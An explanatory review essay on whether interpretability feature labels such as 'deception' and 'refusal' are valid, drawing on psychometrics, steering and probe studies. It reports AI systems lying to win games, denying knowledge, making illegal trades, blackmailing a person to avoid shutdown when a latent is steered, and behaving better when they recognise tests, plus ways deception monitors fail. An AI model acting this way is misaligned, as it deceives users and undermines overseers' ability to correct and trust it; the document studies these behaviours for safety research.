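1. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree substantially (convergent validity).
2. This agreement should exceed the correlation between measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. It should also exceed the correlation between different traits measured by the same method.
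4. The traits should have the same pattern of relations to one another whichever methods are used.

The last three concern discriminant validity, the separation between measures of different constructs. Measures often fail the third, as the schoolchildren's ratings did. A construct can also fail because it isn't separate from an existing one. For example, three subtests of "social intelligence" correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, while each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the subtest of ordinary mental ability that used a similar task. The results therefore gave no support for social intelligence as a separate ability.

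### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers want to know whether a latent labelled "deception" tracks an assistant's attempts to mislead its user, and whether it distinguishes those attempts from fiction. They score transcripts for both deception and fiction using three methods: a latent, a probe and a panel of human raters who see the whole transcript. The correlations below are invented. Bold figures are correlations between two methods of measuring the same trait.

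The first pattern supports the name:

| | Latent: deception | Latent: fiction | Probe: deception | Probe: fiction | Raters: deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent: fiction | 0.20 | | | | |
| Probe: deception | **0.60** | 0.10 | | | |
| Probe: fiction | 0.10 | **0.65** | 0.25 | | |
| Raters: deception | **0.55** | 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.10 | |
| Raters: fiction | 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.10 | **0.70** | 0.15 |

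The lowest bold figure is 0.55 and the highest of the others is 0.25, so the table easily meets the first three requirements. The fourth means little here because two traits have only one relation to compare. Adding a third trait, such as honest error, would make the table more informative.

The second pattern refutes the name:

| | Latent: deception | Latent: fiction | Probe: deception | Probe: fiction | Raters: deception |
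|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent: fiction | 0.70 | | | | |
| Probe: deception | **0.60** | 0.60 | | | |
| Probe: fiction | 0.60 | **0.65** | 0.70 | | |
| Raters: deception | **0.15** | 0.05 | **0.20** | 0.10 | |
| Raters: fiction | 0.60 | **0.60** | 0.60 | **0.70** | 0.15 |

The "deception" latent and probe still correlate at 0.60, so a researcher who compared only those two would reach the same favourable conclusion in both cases. But here the latent correlates at 0.60 with the raters' scores for fiction and at only 0.15 with their scores for deception, so "fiction" would be a better label. This could happen if deception and fiction often appeared together in the probe's training examples.

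If every deceptive transcript were also fictional, even perfect measures of the two traits would correlate strongly, and researchers couldn't use the table to separate them. They can avoid this by including transcripts with both traits, each trait alone, and neither. Psychologists don't have this option because they can't assign personality traits to people. An example with both traits is an assistant that writes a story and passes it off to its user as a lost work by Chekhov.

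Unreliable measures also lower the correlations. If two measures have reliabilities *r*₁ and *r*₂, and their errors are unrelated, then

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods that are as similar as possible. A natural measure of a latent's reliability is its correlation with the corresponding latent in a retrained dictionary. If that correlation is 0.64 and the raters' reliability is 0.81, even a perfect match between the underlying quantities would give an observed correlation of only 0.72. An observed correlation of 0.55 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.76. But unreliability could not explain the second table, where the latent correlates well with the raters' scores for the wrong trait.

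The raters may be wrong too. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from speed-dating transcripts. Their judgments correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but at only about 0.12 with whether the couples exchanged contact details. Both treated negative words as a sign of rejection, although such words weakly predicted attraction in these conversations. People judging deception may likewise share a mistaken idea of what lying looks like.

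Pita's remedy is to divide the construct into parts, judge each part separately with quotations from the text, and combine the judgments by a stated rule. For deception, raters could decide whether the assistant made a false statement, whether it had information that contradicted the statement, and whether the statement was part of a story or game. It also helps if the researchers built the scenario themselves and know what the assistant was told.

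### Comparing contexts and models

Even a valid score may not be comparable between groups. Psychologists call the necessary property measurement invariance: the same level of the attribute gives the same expected score in every group. In a simple model, the expected score in context *g* is

$$E[s\mid\eta,g]=\nu_g+\lambda_g\,\eta$$

where η is the level of the attribute, ν is the baseline and λ is how strongly the score responds to the attribute. Configural invariance means that the same indicators reflect the same construct in each group. Metric invariance also requires equal λ, and scalar invariance requires equal ν as well.

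Suppose η is 1 when an assistant is deceiving and 0 when it isn't, and λ is 1 everywhere. The latent's baseline is 0.2 in ordinary chats and 0.6 in coding sessions, perhaps because it also responds a little to technical language. If 10% of chats and 5% of coding sessions are deceptive, the average score is 0.30 for chats and 0.65 for coding sessions. Coding sessions then look more than twice as deceptive as chats, although deception is half as common in them. A single alarm threshold would have the same problem.

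*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) requires scalar invariance, or its equivalent for ordered answer options, before researchers compare average scores for humans and language models. It adds that comparisons between models, or versions of one model, may need it too. Two models have different activations and usually different dictionaries, so a strength of 3 in one has no fixed relation to a strength of 3 in the other. To compare them, researchers would need a common set of situations in which they know whether each model is deceiving. They could then estimate ν and λ for each model.

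Small changes in format are also worth testing. In a related review, *From Prompts to Constructs* (2027), Lin describes a study of moral dilemmas in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent preferences. If the same change turned a "deception" latent on or off, with no change in what the assistant said or had been told, that would cast doubt on the label.

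### Predictions on new data

The most practical test is whether a latent predicts behaviour in situations that played no part in finding or labelling it. The researcher should choose the latent, the threshold and the expected result before looking at the new data. For example, the latent's activity while an assistant writes a progress report might predict whether the report contradicts the log of the assistant's actions. A new type of task is a harder test than more examples of an old one.

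The result also needs a baseline. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, lists missing baselines among the field's common faults, along with reporting only hand-picked examples. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing sparse autoencoder latents with a probe trained on the original activations, given the same information. Another useful comparison is a classifier whose only input is the text. If it predicts the contradictions as well as the latent does, the latent adds nothing to the prediction.

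Near-perfect prediction can be a warning sign. Cronbach and Meehl point out that an intelligence test item should correlate with age among schoolchildren, but that a correlation of 0.95 would be suspicious. A latent that separates deceptive from honest transcripts without a single error may be detecting a difference in how the researchers made the two kinds of transcript. A latent can also predict well and still have the wrong name. One that responds to running out of time might predict very well when an assistant will invent test results, because assistants that run out of time are more likely to invent them.

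### Validity frameworks for AI

Most work that applies these ideas to AI concerns model behavior. Freiesleben wants researchers to write down a nomological network before they build a benchmark. For reasoning, he suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which places a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence below those. He accepts that the right network for language models may be different.

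Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows how easily a shared cause can be mistaken for an ability. If two benchmarks each correlate at 0.8 with model size and are otherwise unrelated, they will correlate with each other at 0.64. Factor analysis will then find a common "capability" that is really size. Kearns found a dominant factor of this kind in results from a public leaderboard. In his alternative model, size affects capabilities, which in turn affect scores, with some measurement error. This model removed the dominant factor and predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws. In a comparison of latents, text length or topic could similarly produce correlations between otherwise unrelated latents.

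In his review, Lin asks what a human construct should mean when applied to a model. A language model may answer yes when asked whether it worries about the future, but human anxiety presupposes a persisting self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established that language models have either. Lin proposes "computational analogs", which keep a construct's theoretical role but allow for a different mechanism. For example, an analog of deception might drop conscious intention and require that a model asserts something its own information contradicts, and that misleading the user in this way helps it reach a goal. This makes the claim testable. But if a heavily revised construct keeps its old name, readers may assume it has the human meaning, so Lin recommends cautious labels to avoid this jingle fallacy.

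Mechanistic Validity is one of the few frameworks that deals directly with features. It rates sparse autoencoder features as a class between "Proposed" and "Causally suggestive", its lowest levels. In its list of case studies, it gives the top rating to an account of how a toy model does modular addition, where mathematics defines the right answer. The main evidence it finds missing for features is evidence that they agree with other methods and between training runs, and evidence that rules out rival labels. Its traits-by-methods table has results for only one comparison, between autoencoders with different seeds.

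This rating is a little too harsh. Chanin and colleagues' first-letter tests compared latents with probes, although the case study says that no comparisons across methods exist. Agreement between runs is also better for some dictionaries than the case study suggests, such as those that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2. And a rating for the whole class doesn't apply to a latent that someone has tested carefully, such as the one for errors in code. But the criticism of untested labels is fair, and few latents have had even one round of contrast cases.

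Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychology researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with nomological networks, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

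## What does changing a feature's strength prove about its name?

Psychologists can rarely change a trait directly, but interpretability researchers can change a latent by steering or ablation. This tests how the latent affects the model's behaviour, whereas the causal view of validity requires testing what makes the latent active. A latent can therefore pass the steering or ablation test even if its name is wrong.

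### Adding a direction and taking it away

Steering adds a multiple of a direction **v** to the activation:

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+\alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

where α is the dose. With a latent, researchers often set its strength to a chosen value *a* instead. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, do this while keeping the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Only the latent's own contribution then changes:

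$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+\big(a-f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Setting *a* to zero removes the latent. To ablate a whole direction of length 1, a researcher subtracts everything that lies along it:

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v}$$

Removing a latent and removing its direction can have different effects. If latents with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) are both active at strength 1, the activation is (1.6, 0.8). Removing the first latent leaves (0.6, 0.8), which still has a component of 0.6 along the first direction, so some of the first latent's concept may remain. Removing the first direction leaves (0, 0.8). This also removes part of the second latent's contribution, which can damage the concept that latent represents.

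### Sufficient and necessary, under test conditions

If adding a "refusal" direction makes a model refuse requests it would have answered, the direction is sufficient for refusal on those prompts, at that layer and strength. If ablating the direction stops the model from refusing, the direction is necessary under those conditions. Each result has possible explanations other than the direction representing refusal, and the other experiment may reveal them.

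A direction can be sufficient to cause a behavior even if the model does not normally use it. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse depends on the sum of two numbers in its activation, *x*₁ + *x*₂. Harmful requests raise *x*₁, while *x*₂ is zero on every ordinary input. Adding 3 to *x*₂ has the same effect as adding 3 to *x*₁, so a steering experiment would identify both as refusal directions, even though *x*₂ plays no part in the model's ordinary refusals. Ablation distinguishes them, because removing *x*₂ changes nothing on ordinary inputs.

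Ablation can also miss a state that the model uses. If either of two states is enough to trigger a refusal and both are active, removing only one won't prevent the refusal. When ablation does stop the refusals, the cause may be general damage to the model's ability to process the request.

Steering is harder to interpret when the change in activation is large. Templeton and colleagues tested the "errors in code" latent at three times its normal maximum, and some studies go higher. The later layers learned to process activations that occur in training, so their response to an extreme value may have little to do with the latent's ordinary role. Ablation can also push activations outside their usual range. If activations along a direction normally fall between 4 and 6, setting them to 0 is as abnormal as setting them to 10. Researchers can replace the activation with its average instead of zero,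 keep steering within the range found in ordinary text, and compare the result with the effect of a random direction of the same length. Random baselines matter because partly random autoencoders came close to trained ones on causal editing.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about a model's internals by a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their running example is refusal:

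| Type of claim | Question | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict whether the model refuses? | Whether the model uses the information |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often it refuses? | Whether this is the usual mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new kinds of jailbreak (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) |
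| Counterfactual | Would the model have refused this particular prompt if the activation had been different? | Whether the same is true of other prompts |

Label scores and probes provide evidence of association, while steering and ablation provide evidence from intervention. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a successful steering vector is a "control handle". Saying that the model represents honesty, or has a refusal variable, means claiming that the vector matches something the model itself computes with. Joshi and colleagues also treat necessity more strictly than most, as a counterfactual claim about a particular input.

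An average effect can hide opposite effects on individual prompts. If steering raises refusals from 50 prompts in 100 to 70, it may have added 20 refusals, or added 45 and removed 25. Researchers can tell these cases apart by running each prompt with and without steering, a comparison doctors can't make because they can't both treat and not treat the same patient at the same time.

The harder counterfactual question is whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. Raising a latent answers this only if the latent is correctly labelled as the model's recognition of harm. The experiment can therefore show what the latent does, but using the result to draw conclusions about recognising harm assumes that the label is right.

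Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as saying more than the method established. They inferred each claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so the result is evidence about wording more than about false findings.

### Two directions and two behaviours

Changing a feature's strength may change the behaviour it is named after, but this is weak evidence for the name until someone also measures the effect on other behaviours. In the invented results below, a researcher adds two directions, labelled "refusal" and "formality", and records how often the model refuses and writes formally.

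| | Case 1: refuses | Case 1: formal | Case 2: refuses | Case 2: formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Add "refusal" | 70% | 32% | 70% | 75% |
| Add "formality" | 21% | 80% | 65% | 80% |

The "refusal" direction raises refusals from 20% to 70% in both cases, so a researcher who measured only refusals would find equal support for its name. In case 2, both directions seem to produce something broader, perhaps the manner of a cautious official. In case 1, each direction changes its own behaviour and barely affects the other. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and look for it in patients with different brain injuries. Both results are needed, because if we knew only that the "refusal" direction barely affected formality, formality might just be hard to change at that dose. The "formality" direction shows that it isn't.

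Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a preliminary experiment at Anthropic that comes within one result of a double dissociation. They used latents from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Two of the latents were active on the word "green" in similar contexts, and both directly promoted green-related words, so anyone labelling them by the usual methods would probably have called both "green". The researchers then pushed each latent's activity down:

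| Latent suppressed | "What is the color of grass?" | "What is the hex value of green?" |
|---|---|---|
| A | Still "Green" | Changes from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue |
| B | Changes from "Green" to "Red" | Not reported |

Latent A seems to concern green as a colour code, and latent B seems to concern green as a word. Consistent with this, A feeds into later latents that predict the digits of colour codes, while B feeds into later latents for naming colours, including one that makes the model output "green". The dissociation would be complete if suppressing B left the colour code unchanged.

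Goel and colleagues also tested whether such differences are predictable. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.446 using each latent's top activating examples and the words it directly promotes. Adding a list of the later latents each one influences improved the score to 0.355. The test was small and the groups were deliberately difficult, but it shows that the evidence behind most labels can be nearly useless for predicting which of several similar latents affects an answer.

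In a more safety-relevant case, the researchers compared latents related to desperation in a scenario where an AI assistant is about to be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Strengthening one of the latents made it blackmail the person, but strengthening the others had no effect. The latent that caused blackmail was connected to later latents for acting on desperation, while the others were connected to latents for discussing it.

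This supports distinguishing desperation as a subject from desperation as a motive, but motive is not the only possible explanation. The model usually refuses to blackmail after recognising the test, so a latent that only weakened this recognition could also lead to blackmail. Checking whether the steered model still recognised the test would help separate the two explanations, as would steering the same latent in situations where desperation should lead to something other than blackmail.

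### When separate detectors have mixed effects

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) extend this kind of test to four concepts in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated about 383,000 sentences from a grammar, each with a known voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). They then trained several types of sparse autoencoder on the activations these sentences produced in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

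The latents looked well separated as detectors, because most responded to only one concept. But each concept was spread over many latents, and classifiers kept improving as they were allowed to use more of them, up to at least ten.

The researchers then chose the latent with the greatest estimated influence on each concept value, such as "past tense", and set it to five times its maximum. A probe on the model's last layer measured how the probability of each value changed. Their selectivity score divides the intended effect by the sum of the side effects on other concepts:

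$$S_i=\frac{|\Delta\log p(z_i)|}{\sum_{j}|\Delta\log p(z_j)|}$$

where *zᵢ* is the intended value and the sum covers the values of the other three concepts. In 11 of the 12 settings they report, the average was between 0.25 and 0.33. A score of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. That sounds worse than it is, because the sum has seven to nine terms, so a typical side effect is about half as large as the intended one. It is still a serious problem for a label. If steering with a "past tense" latent also makes sentences noticeably more negative, "past tense" describes what activates the latent better than what it does.

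The side effects were at least predictable. When the researchers steered with two latents at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. Mueller and colleagues describe the latents as disjoint, because they don't interfere with each other, but not independent, because each affects several concepts. An engineer might be able to cancel a known side effect with a second latent. But the experiment used simple artificial sentences and strong steering, so latents may be more or less selective in ordinary use.

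The results also agree with a finding by Arad and colleagues, which Mueller and colleagues cite, that the latents that detect a concept in the input are different from the ones that control it in the output. A label such as "baseball" should therefore specify whether the latent responds to baseball, makes the model write about baseball, or both.

### Do well-labelled latents steer better?

The largest comparison of steering methods is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It takes its concepts from the labels of public Gemma Scope latents, 500 for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The model answers ordinary instructions while researchers steer it towards a concept. A language model then rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept (*C*), follows the instruction (*I*) and reads fluently (*F*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

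$$S=\frac{3}{1/C+1/I+1/F}$$

An answer that gets a 2 for the concept and a 1 for each of the other two criteria scores 1.2 overall. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, which is what happens when steering is so strong that the model can only repeat "bridge".

Prompting, which tells the model to include the concept, worked best, followed by finetuning. Sparse autoencoders did worse than difference-in-means directions at both steering and detecting concepts. Prompting's success is useful for choosing a tool but isn't evidence about the names of internal states. The comparison with difference-in-means is more relevant, though slightly uneven. Difference-in-means had 144 examples for each concept, half with it and half without, while the autoencoders had only their existing labels. A low score could mean that a label was wrong, that the latent detects the concept without making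 the model produce it, or that the steering strength was unsuitable.

Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether choosing latents more carefully would improve steering. They matched latents in Gemma-2-9B to the tags that users attach to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", kept the best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each latent separately. With these changes, the autoencoders came close to LoRA, a common finetuning method, but still did worse than prompting. Part of the gain came from a filter that kept only latents with a high predicted effect on the output, so the result covers only a small, selected group. But latents chosen without this filter also tended to produce the concepts in their labels.

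Successful steering doesn't by itself confirm a latent's label, though Jørgensen and Hansen suggest it would confirm what we might consider the "ground truth" label. If a judge checks only whether an answer mentions baseball, a latent for American sports would also score well, as long as baseball came up often. To support "baseball" over "American sports", the researchers would have to show that steering with the latent doesn't also produce answers about basketball.

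If a good label were strong evidence of a causal role, autoencoders with better labels should be better for steering. To test this, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*) trained 90 autoencoders across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by the labels' detection scores, and steering by the AxBench score on 100 latents from each autoencoder.

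The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's τ of 0.30 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42). Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also the better one for steering about 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The agreement was strongest in the sparsest dictionaries, with a τ of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, and had disappeared by an L0 of about 500. Jørgensen and Hansen, by contrast, found indications that they could steer with both sparse and less sparse dictionaries when they chose latents by their match to a tag.

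Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its next word. This improved steering by about 53% on average over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation between steering and interpretability fell to about zero. The selection itself may explain some of this drop, because keeping only the most effective latents leaves less variation in steering for interpretability to predict. The study also compares whole autoencoders, so it doesn't establish whether the best-labelled latents within one autoencoder steer best. Even so, a high label score clearly can't replace testing a latent by intervening on it.

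### Does a useful direction need an accurate name?

Some researchers think that whether a direction matches a concept matters less than whether it is useful. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue that the field's practical successes have come from "highly-incomplete but useful understanding" of models. They recommend trying simple methods first and judging methods by how well they perform on measurable tasks that stand in for a real safety goal.

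The main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple vector, despite years of work on using them to find cleaner directions.

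The pragmatic argument is convincing when researchers can measure the result they want. If subtracting a vector stops a model from swearing and leaves its other abilities intact, it hardly matters whether the vector stands for swearing, anger or informality. But how to interpret the Sonnet 4.5 result depends on whether the vector's name is accurate. The 8% is a better estimate of how the model behaves outside tests only if subtracting the vector mainly removed the model's awareness of being tested. If it also weakened the model's ethical restraint, the intervention would have caused some of the bad behaviour. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from the 8% alone, but measuring the effect of subtracting the vector in situations that the model doesn't take for tests would help.

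Anthropic's interpretability team has changed direction in a similar way. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team once concentrated on fully decomposing models into interpretable parts and now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more important to monitor activations directly. Another is that investigating unwanted behaviour often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Names still matter in this more practical work. A monitor can be useful even if it only predicts bad behaviour, but an investigator who reports that a model acted out of desperation needs "desperation" to be the right word.

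The main objection to the pragmatic position is about what happens when conditions change. Nanda and colleagues themselves warn that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways the task and the goal might diverge. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a forum review of their statement, objects that this advice doesn't explain how anyone would notice that a task no longer measured progress toward the goal.

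Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a substitute task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would work on that task but fail elsewhere. They cite classifiers built on sparse autoencoder latents, which did poorly on data unlike their training data. Nanda and colleagues had expected such classifiers to be more robust because they were interpretable, but report that this was largely wrong, so readable labels did little to help the classifiers on unfamiliar data.

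An inaccurate name can also hide a failure. Suppose a direction labelled "evaluation awareness" responds to the stock phrases of older safety tests. It works well until developers write more realistic tests without those phrases. The direction then stays inactive, and anyone who trusts the name will conclude that the model no longer suspects a test. If the label had been "stock phrases of safety tests", they would have concluded only that the phrases were absent.

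## Do features labelled "deception" track deception?

Wrongly labelling a latent "deception" could be especially harmful, because a developer might take the latent's inactivity as a sign that the model is being honest. The label is also hard to test, because whether a sentence is deceptive depends on what the speaker believes and wants, as well as on the words.

### What counts as deception

On common accounts, deceiving someone requires a statement or act, a belief that it will mislead, and an aim to mislead. The statement can be true. A dealer who says a car has had only one owner, knowing the owner was a driving school, is deceiving the buyer without lying.

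AI researchers keep different parts of this definition, and *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compares several versions. Ward and colleagues require the speaker to intentionally communicate something it does not believe. Park and colleagues require only that a system regularly produce false beliefs in others as a means to some end other than the truth. DeLeeuw and colleagues avoid assumptions about belief and ask whether the output misrepresents reality, appears strategically misleading, or fails to acknowledge uncertainty. Their criteria are easier to apply but make honest errors hard to exclude, since a model can confidently invent a reference without aiming to mislead.

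If a latent tracks whether a model is deceiving its user, it should stay inactive in all of these cases:

| Case | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The model gives the wrong date for a treaty because it learned the wrong date | The belief that the statement misleads |
| Fiction | The model writes a thriller whose hero lies to the police | The aim to mislead the reader |
| Role play | A user asks the model to play a dishonest shopkeeper | The aim to mislead the user, who asked for the lies |
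| Sarcasm | "Wonderful, another error message" | The aim to mislead, since the listener should see through it |
| Text about deception | The model summarises a fraud trial | Both the belief and the aim |

Omissions are harder to classify. A model that declines to reveal its instructions is keeping a secret, but it is lying if it denies having any.

### What does the model believe?

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann argued in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that reading beliefs from activations faces both empirical and conceptual obstacles. The empirical obstacle was that early truth probes failed on simple variations. For example, a probe trained on plain statements did poorly on their negations.

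Later work partly explains such failures. Bürger and colleagues found that probes can confuse falsehood with negation, because a plain false statement can produce much the same activations as a sentence containing "not" (recounted in Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026, *Beyond Liars' Bench*). To fix this, they used two directions, one for truth and one for whether the sentence is affirmative or negated.

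The conceptual obstacle would remain even if a probe sorted every test statement correctly. Suppose it separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Spain", and does equally well on a thousand similar pairs. It might be tracking the model's beliefs, common opinion, or what an encyclopaedia would print. These agree on uncontroversial facts, so the test can't distinguish them. They differ when the model's information differs from common opinion, but then the researcher usually has no independent record of what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann didn't rule out beliefs in language models, but argued that success at sorting true statements from false ones doesn't show that a probe has found them.

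Testing a deception detector requires examples that we can confidently label as deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argue that researchers don't yet have such examples. Labelling an example as strategic deception means making claims about the model's beliefs and goals, which are hard to establish. They think several workarounds are valuable but not enough on their own.

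Researchers can more confidently label a test case as a lie if they told the model to lie, but the model is then following an instruction and may not be trying to mislead anyone. Unprompted cases are more realistic, but a mistake may look the same as a lie. So when a "deception" latent stays inactive on an apparent lie, the latent's label may be wrong, the model may have no general state of deceiving, or the test case may not be deception.

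### Bluffing in a game

DeLeeuw and colleagues tested labelled latents on a version of the party game Secret Hitler, in which players have hidden roles. They gave each model a made-up record of the game up to the sixth round and made it the secret leader of one side. The other players then demanded to be told which side it was on. A rule forbade lying, but the incoming president could pardon anyone who broke it, so a false answer was the easiest way to win.

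All 38 models lied at least once, but this doesn't show how often they lied, because the researchers ran between 2 and 30 trials per model. A model that lies 5% of the time has a 79% chance of lying at least once in 30 trials. The political theme didn't cause the lying, since all six models that played a version with snails and slugs also lied.

The researchers then looked at latents from Gemma Scope. Those labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Only the one labelled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active.

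The latent for misinformation in the news was inactive, as its label predicts, because a player who lies about their team isn't spreading false news. The two latents with general labels did much worse, because a lie told to win a game seems to fall under both labels. The secrecy latent looks more promising, but everyone in this game has a secret. To know whether it responds to lying, we would have to check whether it is also active when the model admits its role.

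The researchers used a commercial tool to turn more than 100 deception-related latents up or down in another model, Llama 3.3 70B. The model still claimed to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs. As a comparison, they turned down latents for bananas, which did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

The banana result shows that the tool can suppress a topic. But "I am a Snail" isn't about deception, so suppressing deception as a topic wouldn't prevent the lie. Both results make sense if the latents represent deception as a subject. Alternatively, bluffing in games may be common enough in the training text to have its own latent, or several states may each be enough to produce the lie, so that suppressing one wouldn't prevent it.

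The test is also a questionable example of deception. Whoever wrote the prompt assigned the model its role and knows the truth, and the only people misled are fictional players in a game where everyone expects bluffing. A latent that tracked deception of the user should be inactive here. The study is good evidence against using the current labels to detect deception, but weak evidence about whether either model has a state for deceiving. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be inaccurate or that deception may be spread over many latents, so their subtitle, which calls current safety tools "blind", overstates their findings.

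They report a more positive result from a simulation in which a Llama model acted as a stock trader with inside information. From 149 prompts, they compared the cases where the model made the illegal trade with those where it refused. The two groups formed separate clusters in plots of latent activity. The latents that differed most included ones labelled "securities market regulation", "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns".

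This separates trading from refusing to trade, though DeLeeuw and colleagues describe it as separating deceptive responses from compliant ones. An illegal trade becomes deceptive when the trader hides it, and the same latents might have differed just as much if the model had openly reported the trade. The heatmaps are also weak support, because they show latents chosen for differing most between the groups.

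### Different kinds of lie

If a model has one general state of deceiving, a probe trained to detect it from one kind of lie should also detect others. Kretschmar and colleagues built a benchmark, Liars' Bench, to test this using lies that open models generated. The benchmark varies the model's reason for lying and what the lie is about. According to Moustafa and colleagues, detectors that worked on one kind of lie often failed on another, especially when the transcript alone didn't reveal the lie.

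Moustafa and colleagues took four sets of lies from the benchmark. In one, a model follows an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In another, a model told to keep the user's gender secret denies knowing it. The other two sets concern dangerous subjects. In one of these, the model gives an answer that contradicts the one it gives elsewhere, and in the other it denies having knowledge that it has.

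They trained probes on examples from other sources, including DolusChat, a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. One type of probe reads the activations from the model's answer. Another, the follow-up probe, reads them after the researchers have added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and filled in "No" as the reply. As an upper bound, they also trained a follow-up probe on half of each test set and scored it on the other half. The table shows the AUROC for Mistral Small 3.1 at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

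| Kind of lie | Answer probe, trained on other lies | Follow-up probe, trained on other lies | Follow-up probe, trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about itself, on instruction | 0.84 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Contradictory answer on a dangerous subject | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Denying dangerous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

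In the last row, the follow-up probe ranked an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie 88% of the time. A probe of the same type trained on this kind of lie was nearly perfect. The activations therefore contain information that separates these lies from honest answers, but the direction learned from other lies usually ranks them in the wrong order. Although the follow-up probe's training examples were accurately labelled "deception", the label is a poor description of what the probe learned from them.

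The result appeared in more than one model, since the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B on the same kind of lie was 0.12 in the original benchmark. Reversing the answer probe's scores wouldn't help, because its AUROC would rise from 0.13 to 0.87 on this kind of lie but fall from 0.84 to 0.16 on the first kind.

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of a direct fabrication is inverted when the model falsely denies dangerous knowledge. This is possible, but the result would also fit a probe that had learned to detect confident persuasion rather than deception. Such a probe would classify a cautious "I don't know how to do that" as honest, whether or not it was. The researchers acknowledge that differences between the training and test texts probably contribute to the result.

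The scores in the last column have a similar weakness. When every lie in a set is a denial, a probe may score 1.00 by recognising denials. So these scores show that the two groups of answers differ inside the model, but not that the difference is deception.

More complicated probes didn't solve the problem. Averaged over the four sets and two layers, a linear probe scored 0.47, one that also used products of pairs of coordinates scored 0.42, and one based on Bürger and colleagues' two directions scored 0.48. By contrast, Moustafa and colleagues note that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported near-perfect results in 2025 with the same follow-up question. A probe's high score on one set of lies is therefore a poor predictor of its score on another.

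With the alarm threshold fixed at its default setting, the linear probe on the deeper layer caught 99% of the false claims about the model itself but almost none of the denials of dangerous knowledge.

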